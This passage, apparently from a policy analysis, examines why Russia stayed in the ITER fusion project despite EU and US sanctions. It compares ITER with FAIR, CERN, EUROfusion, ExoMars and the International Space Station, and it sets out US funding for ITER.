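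In 2014 the United States looked more likely to leave than Russia. The Department of Energy had once planned to give ITER $350 million a year, but the project got $200 million in 2014, and the administration asked for only $150 million for 2015. In April 2014 the head of the American team raised the predicted cost from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on energy spending, said she was starting to think American involvement was "not practical". The Senate tried and failed to pull the country out in both 2014 and 2015.

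### What EU law forbids, and where ITER appears

The EU's main trade sanctions on Russia are in one law, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*. The Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers and is separate from the ITER Council, adopted it on 31 July 2014 and has greatly expanded it since the 2022 invasion.

The EU's sanctions on Russia exempt ITER by name. On 8 April 2022, six weeks into the war, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/576* (2022) added article 5l to the original sanctions law. The article barred EU, Euratom and national programmes from giving money or any other benefit to Russian bodies that the state controls or mostly owns. It exempts cooperation "under the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Agreement", along with joint space programmes. Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, and the Kurchatov Institute are both state bodies, so without the exemption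 European agencies would have risked breaking the law by working with them on the reactor.

For most of the other bans, ITER's suppliers have to rely on a more general allowance for civil nuclear work. *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes* (Grigolli and Piacentini, 2023) distinguishes two forms an allowance can take. If the regulation contains an outright exception, like the one for ITER in Article 5l, a company can go ahead without a permit, but it is responsible if it has misread the law. Otherwise, it has to ask a national authority for a permit. That takes longer, but if the company has told the truth, the authority is mostly responsible for any mistake.

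| What the EU restricts | What it allows for ITER work |
|---|---|
| Public money and other support for Russian state bodies | Exempt by name, no permit needed |
| Exports to Russia of dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) and other sensitive technology | Permit possible for civil nuclear research, but not normally for military users |
| Imports of listed Russian goods, such as iron and steel | Permit possible for civil nuclear research or to finish a civil nuclear facility |
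| Public contracts with Russian suppliers | Permit possible on the same grounds |
| Russian ships in EU ports | Permit possible for goods that civil nuclear facilities strictly need to function |
| Russian lorries on EU roads | No nuclear exemption |

(The rows on ships, lorries and public contracts give the rules as ministers adopted them in April 2022.)

Suppose a French company wants to sell ultra-high-vacuum pumps to a Russian laboratory that tests parts for ITER. The pumps have been on the EU's restricted list since April 2022. France could license the sale as civil nuclear research, but normally not if it had good reason to think the laboratory was a military user, or if the laboratory was on the EU's list of military users. A company can't always guess who is on that list. Grigolli and Piacentini give the example of the All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics, a nuclear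 weapons laboratory with a civilian-sounding name.

The export rules also forbid licensing intellectual property related to dual-use goods to anyone in Russia, or for use there. The ITER Agreement lets national export laws take precedence, so a European company that owes a Russian laboratory a free research licence under the Agreement may need permission before granting it.

Many of these permits depend on the phrase "civil nuclear capabilities", which the regulation never defines. Most of the relevant articles also contain the phrase "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research and development", which easily covers ITER. The article on ports lacks this second phrase, and the omission became a problem in 2022.

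Under a separate regulation, the EU freezes the assets of listed people and organisations. Listing Rosatom or the Kurchatov Institute would hurt ITER more than any of the trade rules, because European companies could generally no longer pay or supply them. By early 2023 the list contained 1,499 people and 209 organisations. Grigolli and Piacentini found nobody on it who was specifically involved in Russia's civil nuclear sector. They checked only EU lists up to that point, so their finding doesn't establish the current status of every institute and official that deals with ITER. But the broad picture had not changed by September 2026, according to *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector* (Mukhina, 2026), an article about Rosatom's role in making fuel at a German plant.

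Russia's continued membership in ITER is therefore less exceptional than it looks. Harici reports that EU countries bought €347.9 million of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025, with the Netherlands and France accounting for more than 90 percent. A government that still buys this fuel is unlikely to begin sanctioning Russia's nuclear industry by ending cooperation on a research reactor.

### Washington's limits

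The United States imposed sweeping trade sanctions soon after the invasion but did not announce a policy on science until 11 June 2022, when it said it would "wind down" federally funded research with Russian state institutions. Mitch Ambrose, who edited a science policy news service at the American Institute of Physics, reported that projects begun before the invasion could finish and that organisations outside government could decide for themselves. Partnerships under binding international agreements would continue. A White House spokesperson pointed out that ITER's rules did not allow the members to expel anyone.

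The United States could still have withdrawn, but it would have lost its place in the experiments while Russia kept its own. Leaving therefore made no sense as a way of punishing Russia.

The members also had to replace the Director-General, Bernard Bigot, who died in May 2022. In September the Council chose Pietro Barabaschi. The choice had to be unanimous, so Russia, the United States and Europe all agreed on him less than seven months after the invasion. A long vacancy would have been very damaging, because specialists were then discovering how bad the faults in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes were.

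### The magnet that needed a ship

Six ring-shaped magnets, the poloidal field coils, will circle the reactor and control the plasma's shape and position. Russia made the top one, poloidal field coil 1, which is nine metres across and weighs 200 tonnes. Leonid Khimchenko, a senior scientist on the project, told the news agency AFP that the reactor would not work without it.

The coil was due to leave St Petersburg for Marseille in May 2022. But from 16 April the EU closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships and to any that had switched from the Russian flag since the invasion began. The only nuclear grounds for a permit were the transport of fuel and of goods "strictly necessary for the functioning of civil nuclear capabilities". The coil did not clearly qualify, because the reactor it was for would not run for years.

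In July, Leonardo Biagioni, a senior finance official at Europe's domestic agency, said some Russian shipments had stopped because "we are not finding a way to move items". He expected a noticeable delay to the project. ITER's spokesman disagreed. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022) quotes him as seeing "remarkably little effect" and no problem with the coil, which workers were then packing.

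The ship sailed on 1 November for a voyage of about two weeks. AFP's report, *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022), attributed the delay to the ban on Russian ships, while ITER's spokesman said it had been difficult to find a ship. Both explanations probably describe the same problem. The ban applied to ships, not their cargo, so a ship from another country could bring the magnet in without a port permit, but not every shipowner would have wanted to load in St Petersburg that year.

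The delay did no harm because the ITER Organization did not plan to install the coil for several years. At the end of 2026, crews had still not finished the ring of sector modules that it will sit above. If assembly had been waiting for the coil, the six-month delay would have cost about €68 million at 2022 prices, assuming it wasted half of the ITER Organization's staff and running costs, as in the earlier example of a missing magnet.

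### Lorries, banks and people

Smaller parts came by road. The EU had banned Russian haulage companies in April 2022, but not all the goods they carried, so hauliers from other countries could presumably take over. In November, ITER's spokesman told Science|Business that electrical equipment had kept arriving throughout the year, with delays of a few weeks.

Payments are harder to trace. The bans on financial support apply mainly to European money going to Russia, and those in Article 5l would not stop the Russian government from paying its dues to an international organisation in France. But a transfer needs banks able and willing to handle it. Fusion for Energy said in 2022 that it understood Russia would do its utmost "to find a solution" for its contributions in both parts and cash, which suggests that paying was no longer routine. The agency did not say what the solution would be.

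Other banking rules could have been a nuisance for Russian suppliers. Under the April 2022 rules, a company established in Russia could not keep more than €100,000 in any one EU bank unless it needed the deposit for permitted trade. A supplier that wanted to hold €2 million in France to pay for installation work would have had to show that its business with ITER was permitted.

Russian staff had fewer difficulties. The bans on technical help cover help to people in Russia or for use in Russia, so a Russian engineer can work in France on a part that will stay there. The EU also exempted individual exchanges from its ban on public support. According to Harici, Russian engineers still work alongside Europeans at the site. But sending sensitive drawings to a colleague in Moscow could require a permit.

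### Was the auditors' warning right?

In November 2022 the European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's involvement "presents a risk of further delays and increased costs", noting that Russia still owed ITER several components and annual payments. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reported that ITER disputed the warning. An ITER spokesman told Science|Business that nothing at the time suggested Russian parts would be late, and that contacts in the Russian government kept promising to support the project. Fusion for Energy was more cautious and said that nobody could yet quantify the effect.

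The auditors were right to call it a risk. The spokesman's evidence was weak at the time, since much of it was assurances from a government that had also denied planning to invade Ukraine. But he was right about the deliveries, as even the European Parliament later accepted. The schedule slipped by years because of welding problems and pipe corrosion, which the spokesman had described in the same interview as "to be expected" in such a complex project.

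They also make it hard to measure exactly how much delay the sanctions caused. A late magnet need not delay a project that has already stopped to repair its vacuum vessel. The same shipping trouble might have mattered more if everything else had been on time.

Sanctions also disrupted deliveries from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company. A private company can look for another supplier, at some cost, but ITER's members had agreed years earlier that Russia would supply the top coil, and there was no spare.

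### The argument in Brussels

In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament, including Alice Teodorescu Måwe, asked the European Commission what it planned to do about Russia's participation in ITER. They complained that the EU's newly published plan to stop depending on Russian energy, including nuclear energy, "is silent on fusion energy". KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research centre that tracks organisations still involved with Russia, quoted the complaint in its entry on ITER.

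That July, Jørgensen replied that only Moscow could decide to leave. According to a summary on Ground News (2025), he added that Russia's influence was "minimised".

He was partly right, since the other members can outvote Russia on ordinary business. But Russia keeps its veto on the biggest decisions, however cool diplomatic relations become.

In April 2026, Parliament passed a more practical resolution, which called for the EU to strictly enforce its sanctions on ITER work, including the limits on buying from Russian suppliers for Europe's own share of the parts. Under the April 2022 rules on public contracts, Russian subcontractors may account for no more than 10 percent of a contract's value without a permit.

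Stricter enforcement would affect few of Russia's dealings with ITER. Europe does not buy the magnets and electrical equipment that Russia contributes, so rules on public contracts do not apply to them. Parliament can make sure European money does not reach Russian industry through subcontractors, but it cannot affect the main exchange, in which Russia delivers parts and receives scientific results.

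Ukrainian critics want the EU to go much further. Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, writing in European Pravda, rejects the idea that the treaty prevents Europe from acting. She accepts that CERN works under different rules but argues that its break with Russia shows that the real obstacle is a lack of political will. She also objects that institutes linked to the Kurchatov Institute do defence work for the Russian state while taking part in ITER.

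Lapenko is wrong if she means that Europe could have removed Russia, but her argument is stronger against choices Europe and the ITER Organization have made. EU ministers chose to name ITER in their list of exemptions. They had a good reason, since Euratom would otherwise have struggled to honour the treaty, but they could have limited the exemption to the work the treaty requires.

ITER's defence has changed little since Motojima's letter, except that it now emphasises benefits more than neutrality. On an earlier visit to Russia, Barabaschi called the country's contributions essential, "like those of all other ITER Members", according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Rosatom and ITER DGs discuss the progress of the international nuclear fusion*. The machine does need every member's parts, but this doesn't answer the critics, who accept that and object to what Russia gets in return.

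The dispute has become more awkward for the European Commission as fusion has become a higher priority. On a visit to the site on 7 September 2026, Jørgensen called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). He said the Commission was working on a fusion strategy and wanted the EU to be first to bring fusion energy to market. Two days later, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise as a dilemma.

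### Why Moscow wants to stay

Russia could have left ITER at any time since 2017, or withheld the magnet in response to sanctions. It did neither, probably because ITER is worth a lot to it and costs it little in foreign currency. Valery Falkov, the minister of science and higher education, said in July 2026 that investment by Russian companies and research teams provides 90 percent of the country's contribution. He explained that much of the effort goes into designing and making advanced components in Russia before shipping them to France (Mulko 2026, *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами*).

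The work has also left Russia with new factories. To make its share of the magnets' superconductors, it set up a plant at a Rosatom site in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes a year. Sputnik cites reports that this superconductor industry is the greatest benefit Russia has had from ITER. Sputnik has an incentive to promote the gains, but this claim makes Russia look less generous, so it is more believable than most of what the outlet publishes about the project.

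Staying in ITER also brings Russia prestige. Most other large scientific collaborations in the West have closed to Russian state institutions. After meeting Barabaschi, Alexey Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, said their talks had underlined "the inviolability of Russia's position" in fusion research. A seat on the ITER Council can help a government that is trying to show its people that sanctions have not isolated it.

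### New ties in 2026

In June 2026 Barabaschi went to Russia again. He spoke in a session on large scientific facilities at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, the government's main annual showcase for business. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, moderated the session. On 4 June the two men signed an agreement on scientific and technical cooperation. According to ITER (2026), it covers exchanging scientific information, doing joint research, training young scientists and engineers, and jointly supervising doctoral students. Barabaschi also gave a lecture and received an honorary doctorate from the institute.

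On 15 July a Kurchatov delegation led by its director, Iuliia Diakova, made a return visit to the ITER site to discuss what the agreement would cover. ITER (2026) lists disruptions, runaway electrons and training for tokamak operators among the likely subjects. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly collapses and releases its energy onto the walls. This can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, and a beam of these runaway electrons can damage the inside of the vessel. ITER's plasma will store far more energy than that of any earlier tokamak, so every member has an interest in solving the problem.

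Falkov arrived the next day with a delegation of 20. It included the head of Russia's domestic agency, Rosatom's research director and the head of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. They met Russian staff and toured the sites where crews were installing Russian microwave generators and a Russian test facility for port plugs, the large blocks that carry equipment through openings in the vessel. Falkov called ITER "a unique space of trust". Barabaschi spoke of the value of working together towards a scientific goal.

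International organisations routinely receive members' ministers, and refusing Russia's would have meant treating it differently from the other six members. But nothing in the treaty required the ITER Organization to agree to train doctoral students with the Kurchatov Institute, or required its head to accept an honorary degree there. The EU's exemption for cooperation under the ITER Agreement probably makes their joint research lawful, but that does not mean the EU asked for it.

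The agreement is defensible on scientific grounds. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute built the first tokamak in 1954, and the institute has worked on many parts of ITER, including its magnets, heating systems and measuring instruments. Research on runaway electrons also seems unlikely to help the Russian army much. The political benefit to Moscow is more obvious, because a state institute that many Western laboratories now avoid can say that it supervises doctoral research with the world's largest fusion project.

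Kovalchuk went further in December, when he claimed at the congress of young scientists that "we have agreed" on "a number of places" for Russia in ITER's management. The remark comes from the state news agency RIA Novosti, a media partner of the congress, and appeared in Prime's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026). In the quoted remark, Kovalchuk did not name the posts, give a date or say who the agreement was with. ITER had published no confirmation by 5 December.

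The claim could still be true, though if a senior appointment went to a Council vote, Russia would need the support of either Europe and at least two other members, or all five other members if Europe was opposed. Anyone appointed would work for the ITER Organization, not for Moscow. Even so, Jørgensen would find it harder to tell Parliament that Russia's influence was "minimised" if several Russians had just joined the management.

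## Why did other science projects break with Russia when ITER did not?

The treaty protected Russia's seat at ITER, but it doesn't explain why the other members kept working with Russia. FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Germany, has no legal way to exclude Russia either, but it cancelled its Russian contracts anyway. A more likely explanation is that Europe could not finish ITER without other governments' parts and money, whereas Germany was already paying for most of FAIR.

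ITER can be compared with five other projects, including CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates Europe's fusion research; and ExoMars, a European mission to put a rover on Mars.

| Project | Russia's status in early 2022 | What Russia supplied | Could others replace it? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Member by treaty | Magnets, electrical equipment | Yes, but slowly | Work continued |
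| FAIR | Treaty party and shareholder | Accelerator and detector parts, money | Yes, mostly from Europe | Contracts cancelled, shareholding kept |
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | Researchers, detector parts, running costs | Mostly | Agreement lapsed in November 2024 |
| EUROfusion | Outside partner | Research contacts | Little to replace | Contact with state bodies suspended |
| ExoMars | Partner by agreement between space agencies | Rocket, landing platform, heaters | Yes, with a six-year delay | Cooperation ended in July 2022 |
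| International Space Station | Partner by treaty | Propulsion, crew launches | Not soon | Work continued, now agreed to 2030 |

### A shareholder with no contracts

In October 2010, Russia signed the treaty that created FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research. Rosatom holds the Russian share in the company building the accelerator in Darmstadt. Cramer reports in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that Russia agreed to pay 17.3 percent of the construction cost, or €178 million.

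On 17 March 2022 FAIR's other European shareholders froze all current and planned activities with Russia (FAIR (2022)). The project then cancelled its Russian supply contracts under the EU sanctions and reordered the parts, mainly in Europe. But FAIR says the treaty and Rosatom's shareholding are still valid, and that independent lawyers found no grounds for excluding Russia under international or company law.

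FAIR's annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*, report that the Russian shareholder has kept paying, except in 2022, but less than its share. Russian contributions to the cost of commissioning, the work of getting the accelerator running, are blocked. The FAIR Council approved a commissioning budget of €93.85 million for 2026, but managers can spend only €77.57 million of it. The difference of €16.28 million is 17.3 percent of the total, which is Russia's share. Managers have had to prioritize the commissioning work to fit the smaller budget. In 2025 they held talks with the Russian shareholder about what it still owes and how it will help pay for operation, but reached no agreement.

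None of this has stopped the project. In July 2025 the FAIR Council extended the treaty by ten years, according to *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025), an announcement by GSI, the neighbouring German laboratory that owns most of FAIR. The announcement does not mention Russia, so it is unclear whether Rosatom voted for the extension, abstained or stayed away.

FAIR is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a treaty without an expulsion clause was enough to keep Russia working at ITER. Even when such a treaty prevents governments from removing a member, they can still refuse to buy from its factories or invite its scientists.

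The ITER Agreement protects working relations to some extent. In 2022, for example, the members needed Russia's vote to appoint a new Director-General, which gave them a reason to keep talking to Russia. But the Agreement could not have forced the EU to exempt ITER from its sanctions or to let the Russian magnet in.

### CERN let its agreement run out

CERN could break with Russia much more easily than ITER could, because Russia was never a CERN member state. Russia had been an observer since 1991, which let it attend meetings of the laboratory's Council, and a separate cooperation agreement covered the scientific work. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022.

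The cooperation agreement took effect in December 2019. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice, according to CERN (2023). In June 2022 the Council announced that it intended to let the agreement expire, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. Relations with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

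About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the laboratory used the long delay to help some of them find jobs elsewhere, and that about 90 got posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

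CERN allowed one group of scientists in Russia to continue. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, and CERN kept its separate agreement with the institute. The institute is legally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its staff. CERN now allows no new joint projects with the institute, and only people who were already involved may take part.

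DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy organisation, calls the institute "allegedly" international and wants CERN to cut it off too. Supporters told Physics Today that the agreement keeps a channel open. A physicist in Dubna could keep working at CERN while one at a national institute in Moscow could not, and the main difference between them was their employers' legal status. So legal form seems to matter, though FAIR shows that it isn't enough on its own.

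### Were Russia's parts too hard to replace?

CERN could manage without Russia's contributions. Its research director, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that CERN and its partners would have to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs over several years for upgrades. These sums are modest for a laboratory with an annual budget of more than a billion francs.

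CERN had also started preparing early. In *CERN Status and News*, an April talk, Mnich (2022) said the laboratory had already taken over the work others were due to do on its accelerator upgrade. Its advisers had urged the experiments to stop relying on Russia for urgent parts wherever possible. He later thought this had succeeded in most cases, though he admitted that some science might suffer.

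Earlier Russian contributions were not at risk. One CERN detector contains brass from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings, and Russia delivered the brass as finished parts in 2002 and 2003.

FAIR also says it can get everything it needs without Russia, but it has an interest in saying so. Its accelerator work was 68.4 percent complete in December 2025, against a planned 88.1 percent. FAIR mainly blames slow manufacturing in partner countries and at some companies. The accounts don't separate out the delay from replacing Russian parts, so the break may have set FAIR back more than its own page suggests.

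In these two cases, Russia's parts could be replaced and the projects broke with Russia, as one would expect. But the European Space Agency (ESA) also broke with Russia over ExoMars, where Russia's parts were very hard to replace. Russia was to launch the Rosalind Franklin rover in September 2022 and had built its landing platform, some of its instruments and the radioactive heaters that would keep the rover warm at night. According to ESA, the launcher, the spacecraft and the rover had all passed their flight readiness reviews.

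On 17 March 2022 ESA's member states unanimously concluded that they could not go ahead with the ExoMars mission that year, and in July they told the agency to end the cooperation with Russia permanently. They then had to find another rocket and another way to land. *Europe goes to Mars* (Kiraly, 2024) reports that NASA, which had dropped out of the mission years earlier, agreed in May 2024 to help fill the gap. *Exomars / Rosalind Franklin*, from the French space agency CNES, gives a new launch date of October 2028 and a landing date of November 2030.

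ESA therefore accepted a six-year delay to a mission that was almost ready to fly. Yet it stayed in the International Space Station program, where its astronauts live and work with Russians. This is one of the more useful comparisons because the same agency made different choices about the same partner at the same time.

If work stops, a rover can wait in storage, but the International Space Station has people aboard and slowly loses height. Russia supplies the thrust that pushes it back up and steers it clear of debris. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way from day to day, and American solar panels send power to the Russian segment. NASA says neither partner can currently run the station without the other.

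Both sides understood this in 2022. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said it was "impossible to manage the space station without us" (SpaceNews). When ESA ended the rover project, he retaliated by telling the station's cosmonauts to stop using a European robotic arm. NASA looked for ways to keep the station in orbit without Russian help, but it also agreed that year to swap seats, so that each country's spacecraft would carry the other's astronauts. At least one American and one Russian have to be aboard at all times to operate the two halves.

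The arrangement has lasted. In July 2026 Russia agreed to help run the station until 2030, two years longer than it had promised, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). The treaty behind the station explains little of this, because it lets any partner leave on a year's notice.

Depending on each other this closely has drawbacks. Air has leaked for years from a tunnel in the Russian half of the space station, and in June 2026 five of the seven people aboard had to shelter in an American capsule. The two agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are. NASA's inspector general warned that keeping the station going beyond 2030 would require assurances of continued support from its partners (NASA OIG, 2024). NASA cannot simply do without the Russians if relations get worse.

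ITER falls somewhere between the rover and the station. Nobody would have been in danger without Russia's ring-shaped magnet, but the reactor could not have run without it. A replacement was possible, since Europe was responsible for the other five magnets of this type, and in hindsight there was time to make one. But in the spring of 2022 ITER was still officially due to start up in 2025, so losing the magnet looked like a much bigger problem than it would have been.

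ITER's dependence on Russian parts therefore probably helped Russia stay a member in 2022. It explains less about later events such as the 2026 research agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, because the ITER Organization did not need that agreement to get any parts delivered.

### Sensitive technology

Another possible explanation is that fusion research has little military value and is far from making money. The same qualities helped make fusion acceptable to both sides in the Cold War. But they don't explain why ITER was treated differently from CERN, which publishes its results openly and studies particles with no obvious use in weapons or industry.

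EUROfusion is an even better test because it works on the same physics as ITER and shares some of its European funders. After the invasion, it suspended all contact with Russian and Belarusian public bodies and state-owned companies, even between technical experts. It also barred scientists based in those countries from using its computers and the data centre of the Joint European Torus, the tokamak in England. Russians employed by its European members could continue as before. EUROfusion explained that the European Commission was paying part of its costs and that it would follow the Commission's policy.

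European institutions stopped letting Moscow physicists analyse old tokamak data while they were still waiting for a 200-tonne Russian magnet for a new tokamak. If their main concern had been the sensitivity of fusion research, they would have treated the data and the magnet alike, or been stricter about the magnet.

The space station supports the same conclusion. Rockets and spacecraft are much more sensitive than particle detectors, but the United States has repeatedly let work on the station continue despite its restrictions on Russia. Ambrose (2022) notes in *Ukraine Invasion Triggers Push to Cut Science Ties With Russia* that NASA exempted the station when it cut other contacts over Crimea in 2014. In 2022 NASA said that the new American export controls would still allow civil space cooperation with Russia.

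Sensitivity may matter more when governments decide whom to let in. China has never been a partner in the International Space Station and built a station of its own. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese government bodies without special clearance. Russia joined in the 1990s, when relations were good, and by 2022 the other partners could not run the station without it. China never had the chance to become that hard to remove from the station, but it did at ITER because it joined in 2003, before the members had divided up the work.

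### What a break would have cost the host

The EU and France, which host ITER, had spent billions on the site, and a quarrel that drove out other members would have left them with an unfinished reactor. This would explain why EU ministers exempted ITER by name in April 2022.

Germany also had a lot to lose at FAIR, but it still broke with Russia, suspending scientific cooperation with the Russian state within a day of the invasion. The difference is that Germany could afford to carry on with FAIR without Russia. The German shareholder provides €2.19 billion, or 81 percent, of the €2.71 billion in cash now available for the project. When Russian money stopped or fell short, FAIR had to trim its plans and find other suppliers, but it kept its main funder.

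At ITER, Europe depends on six other governments for parts and for more than half of the construction cost. China and India have not joined the sanctions on Russia. If Europe had blocked Russian parts, it would have broken its promises as host and given the other members reason to doubt that their contributions were safe. India is also a shareholder in FAIR, but it pays far too little there to have much influence over Germany's decisions.

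The EU's exemption for ITER is better seen as a sign that European governments wanted to keep the project going than as the reason they did. FAIR got no exemption by name, but its European shareholders had already frozen their cooperation with Russia on 17 March, three weeks before EU ministers adopted the law exempting ITER.

This is an inference from what governments did, and they may have had other motives. Some ministers may have accepted that Russia had a legal right to take part and decided not to try to expel it because they would fail. But FAIR's shareholders faced much the same legal obstacle and still found many steps they could take short of expulsion.

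### How much can six cases prove?

FAIR had a treaty, ExoMars relied on parts that were hard to replace, and CERN and EUROfusion did research of low sensitivity, yet all four broke with Russia. None of these three factors was therefore enough by itself to prevent a break. The cases cannot show how much each factor contributed at ITER, which had all three.

Even the best comparison, between ITER and FAIR, cannot isolate the cause. The projects differ in how much the host pays, how many continents the members come from and how easily others could make Russia's parts. Any of these differences could explain why only FAIR broke with Russia. Separating their effects would require a case such as a version of FAIR with irreplaceable Russian magnets, or a version of ITER for which Europe paid four-fifths of the cost.

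The decisions were also connected. CERN suspended Russia's observer status, and nine days later FAIR's shareholders and ESA's member states acted on the same day. Many of the same governments were involved in all three decisions. They were under the same public pressure and could see what the others were doing. The three breaks are therefore weaker evidence than three decisions by unconnected governments would have been.

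All six cases also concern one country and one war. Russia's part in these projects was useful but seldom large, and most of its partners could turn to richer allies for replacements. Cutting off China would be harder at ITER, where a Chinese-led consortium is assembling the reactor.

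## How do members share ITER while racing each other to fusion power?

ITER's members compete mostly outside ITER. They share an experimental reactor that will never sell electricity, and at home they back national programmes and private companies that hope to sell it. No government has left ITER to protect its own lead, but the competition is starting to draw money away from the project. The United States provided no cash for the ITER Organization in fiscal 2026 and plans none for 2027, though it keeps its seat and vote.

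### China's part in the reactor

China had a small fusion programme when it joined in 2003, and its engineers now do some of the project's most demanding work. Chinese factories make superconducting cable and the feeders that carry electricity and liquid helium to the magnets. Europe hired a Chinese institute in Hefei to make one of the five ring-shaped magnets that Europe was responsible for supplying.

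Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head, told Xinhua in July 2026 that the Chinese side of the assembly consortium had performed "beyond our hopes in terms of time and cost". Assembly was almost six months ahead of schedule that summer, which supports his claim. But he is not a neutral judge, because he has worked with Chinese fusion scientists since 1991, helped set up a French-Chinese fusion centre and holds a Chinese prize for scientific cooperation.

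Bécoulet said that ITER's teams also work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) to plan and simulate experiments and to test prototypes. CNNC is the parent company of CNPE, which leads the assembly consortium.

In 2021 the US government put CNNC on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military and barred Americans from buying their shares. The ban does not stop American and Chinese engineers from working on the same machine. The law that keeps NASA from working with Chinese government bodies does not cover the Department of Energy, which runs the American part of ITER. Export licences are still the main American control on what Chinese engineers can learn there. A CNNC subsidiary is assembling a reactor that the United States partly owns, and neither government seems to regard this as a reason to stop collaborating.

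### America's unreliable money

Congress authorised American participation in ITER in 2005 and reaffirmed it in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). But authorisation does not provide funding, which Congress decides separately every year, so the United States can legally be a member while contributing almost nothing.

In December 2007, two months after the ITER Agreement came into force, the US Congress gave the project $10.7 million for fiscal 2008, although the administration had asked for $160 million. The agreement barred members from withdrawing for the first ten years, but it could not force Congress to fund the project.

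US funding recovered and survived the Senate's attempts to pull out of ITER in 2014 and 2015. From 2007 to 2023, the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation. Congress provided $240 million for 2024 and $200 million for 2025. The administration then asked for $77.5 million for 2026, as the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* shows. Congress gave $170.7 million, and the administration asked for $77.5 million again the following year.

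| Fiscal year | Parts for ITER | Cash for the ITER Organization | Partnerships with private fusion companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $144 million | $56 million | $71.2 million |
| 2026 | $170.7 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 2027 (request) | $77.5 million | $0 | $135 million |

(The figures come from the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.)

In 2025 ITER got a quarter of the US Department of Energy's fusion science budget, nearly three times as much as the department's partnerships with companies. Under the 2027 request, ITER would get a tenth of the budget and less than the partnerships. The administration considers ITER over budget and wants to spend the savings on fusion technology at home. It has also created an Office of Fusion. The department's *Office of Fusion FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $10 million for the office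 to coordinate fusion work and speed up commercialisation.

Congress may again be more generous than the administration. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 energy bill in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* reports that the bill would give the Office of Science, which pays for ITER, $8.53 billion instead of the $7.14 billion the administration wanted. But the office funds many other fields, and Congress gave ITER no cash in 2026 even though it more than doubled the request.

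The department says it is reassessing "how ITER fits in the overall U.S. fusion strategy". One input is an independent, U.S.-led assessment of Baseline 2024 that included experts from several other members. The department still sees benefits in membership because American scientists will get access to an industrial-scale burning plasma, American manufacturers gain experience, and private companies can use ITER's design information.

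### Not paying is cheaper than leaving

The Department of Energy puts the total cost to the United States of building ITER at $6.5 billion, including $1.313 billion in cash for the ITER Organization. By the end of fiscal 2025, Congress had provided about $610 million of that cash. The budget moves the remaining $703 million to unspecified later years.

The department does not call this a default. It still plans to pay eventually, and the ITER Organization may have agreed to wait. But if the organization asks for money in 2026 and 2027 and the United States sends none, the other members will have to cover the gap or slow the work.

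Suppose the organization asks the United States for €78 million a year, as it did in 2022, and gets nothing for two years. The shortfall would be €156 million, about seven months of the organization's staff and running costs at 2022 prices. The United States would keep its vote. If it withdrew instead, it would lose its seat and still owe its full share of construction, so a government that wants to save money is better off staying and withholding payment.

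A later Congress will have to pay much more, or the American parts for the reactor will be late. After 2027 the United States would still have to pay $3.15 billion, nearly half of its total bill. It plans to finish its contribution by the end of 2039, which would take about $260 million a year for 12 years. At $77.5 million a year, it would take about 40 years. The $3.15 billion includes $1.36 billion for unexpected costs, but even if the United States needed none of that, it would have to spend about $150 million a year to finish on time.

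Like India in 2022, the United States is putting parts from its own manufacturers ahead of cash, and some of those parts are essential. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had delivered five of the seven central solenoid modules, which include a spare, and expected to deliver the last two in 2026. It still owes equipment for the reactor's cooling water, fuelling and vacuum systems, and for processing exhaust that contains tritium. The other members therefore have good reason to be patient about the cash.

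### China spends public money, America attracts investors

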